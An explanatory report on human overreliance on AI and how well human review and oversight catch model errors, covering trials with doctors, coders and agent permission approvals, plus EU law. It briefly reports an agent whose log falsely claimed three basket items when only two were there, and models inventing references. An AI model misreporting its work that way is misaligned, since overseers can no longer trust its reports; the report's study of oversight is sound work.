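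Wrong explanations may reduce accuracy more than correct ones improve it. In a trial with 111 medical students, misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

An explanation can help readers reject a wrong answer if it visibly contradicts itself. One of Theta's explanations stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose naturally and on only three questions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.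 Readers can spot a contradiction without leaving the page, so it is much easier to catch than a false figure in a consistent paragraph.

### Who opens the links?

In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants (61%) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Participants were about as likely to open a link when Theta was wrong as when it was right. Yazan and colleagues saw a similar split between people who always check and people who never do.

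Opening a link often failed to correct Theta's mistakes, even though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. This gap may exaggerate the benefit of opening links, because careful people may be both more likely to open them and better at reasoning.

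Links from ordinary chatbots may be less reliable than the ones in this experiment. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park cite an estimate that about 25% of ChatGPT's citations do not support the answer. If an answer had four citations, each with an independent 25% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be 68%. Newer models may do better, but readers still cannot tell whether a link supports the answer without opening it.

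Sohn and colleagues also ran a pilot with six participants, who accepted the model's answer 16% of the time after opening an unrelated source and 58% of the time after opening a matching one. They opened 70% of the sources when the model expressed uncertainty and 30% when it did not. The pilot is too small to suggest much more than that links and expressions of uncertainty are worth testing together.

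A company could instead show the evidence beside the answer, so that users don't have to open the sources. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), displaying web search results helped people detect hallucinations. It also lowered their opinion of the model, because they could see its errors.

Asking the model follow-up questions is an unreliable alternative. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, then try again using follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". Participants changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases but became more confident in 19.

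### How researchers check an answer

People who evaluate sources for a living also miss errors. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) found this in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, where they watched 16 academic researchers use models for their own work. Each participant spent half an hour on a task they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper, while thinking aloud. Most used ChatGPT-4o. The participants did not know at first that the study was about verification.

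Nine of the 16 researchers said outright that they did not trust language models but used them anyway because they were useful. They usually checked an answer when it conflicted with something they already knew. Those new to a topic often knew too little to notice a conflict, and one admitted accepting information that sounded plausible. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that people may never reach that point, especially if they are using a model to learn something new.

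Six participants noticed errors and accepted the answer anyway. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of a model and decided it made no difference, but carefully checked the parts about the dataset that the research depended on. This was a sensible use of limited time, since the version error was harmless.

The attempts to check also failed in several ways:

- Two researchers followed links that led to missing or different pages.
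- One asked three times for sources and received invented references, along with the same two links.
- Some searched a paper for the model's wording and found nothing, because the model had paraphrased the text.
- One discarded a possibly useful paper because the tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

Success could also end the checking too soon. After confirming one quotation, a researcher accepted the next two without looking them up.

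A sample of 16 is too small to show how common these failures are, and a quick decision not to check is hard to detect even when people think aloud. But the study suggests that a link to a whole paper is often not enough. Checking went more smoothly when the tool gave the page number of a quotation, because the researcher could go straight to the passage.

### General and specific warnings

Many chatbots display a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which that warning did not significantly change how often medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest remedies to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

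A longer warning can create doubt without changing what people conclude. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people, some of whom read about the limitations of AI before they saw a misleading AI-written article. In the second experiment, this warning was about 300 words long and explained that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and studies. The warnings lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on participants' reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the specific false claims did reduce the article's influence, but someone has to find the errors first.

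Teaching people how models work can make them worse at using the models. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), final-year high school students solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT suggestions that were wrong half the time. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Reading a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not significantly reduce that share, and it led students to reject more of the right suggestions.

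A general warning has little practical value because it applies equally to every answer. Heeding it means checking or distrusting everything, which isn't realistic for someone who asks a model dozens of questions a day. A specific warning is more useful because it shows people what to check.

Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment that tested specific warnings. The researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths, then had them use it for both kinds of task. The warning about summaries made students significantly more likely to check the summaries, but the warning about maths had no significant effect, and few students checked the maths.

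Some students said they already trusted AI's mathematical abilities, and some said the time limit made them check less often. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, said competing pressures and existing trust had overridden the message. Scientific American gives no figures for the size of either effect and does not report whether the extra checks found any errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a specific warning can prompt checking, but not that it prevents mistakes.

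An earlier study provides better evidence on finding errors. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail, and Blanchard and colleagues report that this improved both error detection and appropriate reliance in three areas. But Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared high-risk with low-risk topics in the same experiment, so researchers do not yet know how much the topic affects people's vigilance.

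People may check a model's output more carefully after seeing its errors than after being told about them. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use AI to draft clinical notes, respondents who had seen errors reported checking more thoroughly, and those who trusted the AI more reported checking less. On average, respondents said they verified 70% of the drafted content. The survey cannot show whether they skipped the other 30% out of complacency or to concentrate on riskier passages.

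But experience does not always help. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who, after learning that one filing cited an invented case, promised not to do it again and then cited more invented cases "at the end of the very next sentence".

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think about a question before they can accept the system's answer. The system might have them answer first, delay its suggestion, or show it only on request.

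Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested these three designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). With help from a simulated AI, 199 people chose which ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. They relied less on wrong suggestions with cognitive forcing than when they saw only a suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who do not, so they may do least for users most inclined to accept an answer without thought.

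*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos and colleagues, suggests that whether people check depends less on the amount of effort than on what they get for it. In five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's mistakes easy to see. Overreliance increased when the explanations were harder to understand and decreased when participants were paid more.

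This helps explain why explanations reduced overreliance in the mazes but increased it in the experiment with Theta. A person can see that a suggested path runs through a wall. But a paragraph of unfamiliar facts that do not contradict each other makes an answer more convincing without making it easier to check, because the reader has nothing to compare the claim with.

Tests with language models have been less encouraging. *To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested 400 people on logic problems from the American law school entrance test and on estimating quantities in images. Participants answered alone, saw a model's advice and then answered again. One version of the advice gave the reasoning but not the answer, another carried a disclaimer, and a third highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high.

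Each of the three designs reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some cases participants became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice. Everyone had to answer alone first, so the experiment shows what the designs add to that step but not whether the step itself helps.

Committing to an answer first also protects people less on writing tasks than on multiple-choice tests. In a 2025 study by Ashktorab and colleagues, 34 people used a model to help them write dialogue based on documents, and some had to read the document or draft their own text first. Hallucinations still sometimes lowered the quality of their work. People often added the model's text to their own correct answer even when the two conflicted, whereas a multiple-choice question would have made them pick one.

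Any design that makes people more sceptical in general also leads them to reject more right answers. Suppose cognitive forcing lowers the share of wrong answers that people accept from 75% to 60%, and the share of right answers from 95% to 90%. If the model is wrong on 5 of every 100 questions, people accept 0.75 fewer wrong answers but reject 4.75 more right ones. Even ignoring the extra time it takes, the design is then worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for a doctor choosing a drug dose, but not for someone choosing a film.

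### Matching the remedy to the task

For people looking up a fact, the evidence is best for links, if the source is easy to understand and the link leads to the relevant passage. Showing the passage beside the answer should help more people, because most do not click links. But the gains in the experiments were modest, so a company should not treat links as proof that its users have checked the answer.

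Specific warnings suit a tool with a known weakness, such as one that describes court decisions inaccurately. A warning beside each description, with a link to the decision, would show a lawyer what to check and make checking quicker. The evidence for specific warnings comes from fewer studies than the evidence for links. The warnings also need updating when the model changes, because users who see warnings about errors they no longer encounter will learn to ignore later ones.

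Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is most promising for experts who make a few serious decisions and can reach a sensible answer alone. A radiologist, for example, can form a view of a scan before seeing the software's suggestion. But the best evidence comes from simulated AI systems, and a benefit has been harder to show with language models.

There is no good evidence that sources, warnings or added effort help people who know too little to judge either the answer or the source. A student with an unfamiliar tax question may doubt the answer, open the cited law and still misread it. People in this position need help from someone who knows the subject.

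## When does human review catch the errors?

Human review works best when reviewers know the subject, have enough time, and can compare the output with evidence that did not come from the model. They also need the authority to reject the output and a reason to care whether it is right. In several recent experiments, reviewers working without some of these conditions missed most of the errors.

A single missing condition can make a review useless. Michael McDonald questioned humanities grant cancellations but had no power to stop them, and Deloitte's staff did not check their citations closely enough. Ibrahim and colleagues note that even skilled professionals may rely on plausible errors when they lack the time or resources to evaluate them.

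### Doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had already learned about the weaknesses of language models. All had 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary medical resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

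Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received recommendations with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. Doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

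The averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but wrong advice still lowered the doctors' scores.

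*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which gave doctors some independent information. All 72 doctors could see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on the judgements of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

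The trial does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. It may also overstate how much other models can help in practice, where several models often make the same error. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's advice themselves, so the other models had no particular reason to share them.

Doctors also miss errors in drafts they are about to send under their own names. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of them with errors. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, as epocrates reports. All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.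 Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

Human review can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that the reviewer can often compare the note with a recording or their own memory of what someone said. Omissions are harder to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't in the note.

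### Code that passes its tests

Researchers can measure review clearly in programming by planting a fault and seeing whether anyone fixes it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

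Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they are is therefore a poor way to identify failed reviews.

Knowledge and time both seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, so even the advanced group missed about four in ten. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair rather than more careful checking.

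A reviewer who reads only an agent's account of its work has no independent evidence that the account is true. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant asked an agent to order a pizza and some side dishes. The agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it. Looking at the basket would have shown that it held only two.

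The same researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the older display. The sample is very small, but the result is a reason not to judge a review tool by how quickly people finish or how sure they feel.

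Giving reviewers an AI-written review does not necessarily help them find the serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers worked with model-written code reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

### Approval by habit

People who approve many harmless requests in a row may stop reading them. Anthropic studied this before it let software take over most approvals in Claude Code, its coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show that users were careless.

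An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. The researchers replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Habit is the obvious explanation for the drop, though testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

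Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Of the 116 it missed, the testers had refused 6. Having a person review every request would therefore have added almost nothing to the automatic check in this test.

The result probably understates how carefully people review work that matters to them. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. The company's usage data suggest that people can still review requests that are worth reading. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans out of preference rather than because of errors, but they clearly weren't approving plans automatically.

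*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that treats each approval as evidence of what the user wants could then request approval even less often. Limits on an agent's permissions avoid this problem because they work whether or not anyone is paying attention.

A heavy workload can have a similar effect on a whole company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output using AI. The company roughly reached the target after ten months. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many code changes, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment.

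However, the rates at which developers reversed or later fixed changes stayed flat. This is evidence that lighter human review need not make software worse. Automated review had expanded at the same time and may have caught faults that people used to find. The rates also reflect only faults that someone noticed, so they would not include an undiscovered security hole.

### When errors become rare

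Reviewers have more trouble staying alert as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did.

The same effect could cancel part of the benefit of a better model. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and a reviewer catches 60% of them, so 8 get through. A new model makes only 5 errors, but the reviewer pays less attention and catches 30%, so an average of 3.5 get through. The new model makes a quarter as many errors, but the number that get through falls by only a little more than half.

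| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Share caught | Errors that get through | Outputs read for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 8 | 83 |
| 12 | 30% | 8.4 | 278 |
| 5 | 60% | 2 | 333 |
| 5 | 30% | 3.5 | 667 |

A smaller improvement in the model could let slightly more errors through. If errors fell from 20 to 12 and reviewers' attention dropped by the same amount, 8.4 would get through instead of 8. With the model that makes 5 errors, at most 5 could get through, so it would still be an improvement even if reviewers caught none. The last column shows why attention is hard to maintain. With the best model, a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors reads 667 outputs for each error they find.

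### Would the model do better alone?

People working with AI often do worse than the AI would alone, so a reviewer may reduce the accuracy of a good model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

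People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one of the pooled studies, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people reached 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

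Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents found and coded the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the much smaller set of results that also included the AI's own performance, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

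Medical studies have found similar and sometimes larger differences. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. Doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

These averages do not show that companies should drop human review. Suppose a model gets 920 of 1,000 diagnoses right. A reviewer corrects 24 of the 80 wrong ones but changes 46 of the right ones to wrong ones. The total falls to 898, so the model does better alone. But if the reviewer can only send doubtful cases for further tests, those 46 mistakes cause delay and expense instead of wrong diagnoses, and catching 24 errors may well be worth it. Vaccaro and colleagues make a related point about radiology and bail decisions,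 where people may be worth including if they prevent rare but extremely serious errors.

The medical cases were also written summaries. Someone had already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record. A doctor at the bedside can check those facts against the patient, which a model working alone from the summary cannot do.

In other experiments, doctors did better with AI. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Senior doctors' accuracy rose from 58.67% to 83.33%, and less senior doctors' accuracy rose from 42.22% to 68.80%. Seeing each case twice may explain a little of these gains. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cites a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 doctors' scores on treatment decisions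 by 6.5 points, although they took about two minutes longer per case.

How people use the model may matter as much as its accuracy. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed multiple-choice answers from 667 people who worked first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Their accuracy rose by an estimated 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama, and they improved even on questions the model could not solve alone. In a second dataset, 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not discuss it with the AI. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone.

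A reviewer who is given a finished draft to approve is more like the people in the second set. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups did different tasks with different AI systems. Still, it is a reason to let reviewers question the model and work through the problem with it, instead of only accepting or rejecting its answer.

### What the law requires

European law gives people some protection from decisions that no human has properly considered. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human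 intervention and contest the decision.

European data protection regulators say in their guidance that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. They say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly practical view in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

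Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets design requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Providers must build these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

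These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. The Act doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. A company could train its reviewers about automation bias and they could still miss most errors, as the trial in Pakistan suggests.

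### Can oversight rules do harm?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. Green also found that the policies still legitimise the use of flawed or controversial systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human who makes the final decision.

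Rules that require human review can also shift blame to the reviewer. If a benefits officer approves a system's wrong decision, the agency can treat the error as the officer's failure, even if it gave the officer two minutes per case and no access to the original file. The managers who bought the system and the company that built it then have less reason to fix it.

Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the proposal before the agency adopted the system. This would move the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the institution.

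Defenders of human oversight can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others, including explaining decisions, respecting people's dignity and keeping someone accountable. They also criticise laws that require human involvement without specifying its purpose.

The case for letting people appeal decisions is stronger than the case for having a reviewer routinely approve them. Someone who appeals can bring facts that the system never had, such as proof that a debt belongs to another person with the same name. Errors are also likely to be more common among contested decisions. If 2% of all decisions are wrong but 20% of contested ones are, a reviewer who handles appeals finds an error in about one case in five instead of one in fifty, which makes it easier to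 stay alert. But appeals do not help people who never learn that a decision was wrong or don't know how to contest it.

The experiments support Green's doubts about whether people can catch errors, at least when they approve long series of plausible outputs. They do not show that all oversight fails, and Green's proposal does not require abolishing it. An agency could keep human review but be required to prove, by testing its own reviewers on its own system, that the review catches errors.

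### Designing a better review

Organisations can start by giving reviewers fewer outputs and more time for each. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 20 errors, and a reviewer can either skim them all and catch 30% of the errors, or read 200 carefully and catch 80% of the errors in those. Skimming catches 6 errors. Carefully reading 200 chosen at random catches only about 3, because those 200 contain about 4 errors on average. But if the organisation can pick out the 200 riskiest outputs, and these contain 14 errors, careful reading catches about 11.

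The gain depends on how well the organisation can predict risk. It should review a small random sample of the outputs it considers safe, or it won't discover which errors its ranking misses. Software can do the checks it does well, such as looking up whether a cited case exists, so people have more time for the rest.

Planted test errors show whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security systems, for example, add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. An organisation can use the results to estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors and also find 6 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, of which about 14 got through. The estimate is only good if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The organisation must also remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before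 those errors do harm.

Telling reviewers what they missed may also help them improve. In the coding experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Practice may explain part of the increase. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions that told participants the right answers. Results tended to be better with such feedback, especially when the AI also explained its advice, but none of the experiments had varied the feedback to test its effect.

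The benefit of seeing an error may fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks immediately following an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an organisation should plant errors regularly instead of testing its reviewers once a year.

A second review helps most when the reviewer does not know what the first one decided. If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of 20 errors, about 3 get through instead of the 8 that one reviewer would miss. The second reviewer adds much less if both miss the same difficult errors. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. For remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, the AI Act will generally require two people to confirm a match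 separately before anyone acts on it. A second review roughly doubles the work, so it makes sense to reserve it for decisions where an error would do serious harm.

Finally, reviewers can record why they approved an output, which makes them answerable for the check. Being answerable reduced errors in the experiments by Le and Kunz, but nobody seems to have tested written reasons with language models in a comparable way. The reason should name the evidence, as in "I compared the amount with the purchase order". In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. If reviewers could give that as their reason, wrong answers would be recorded as carefully reviewed.
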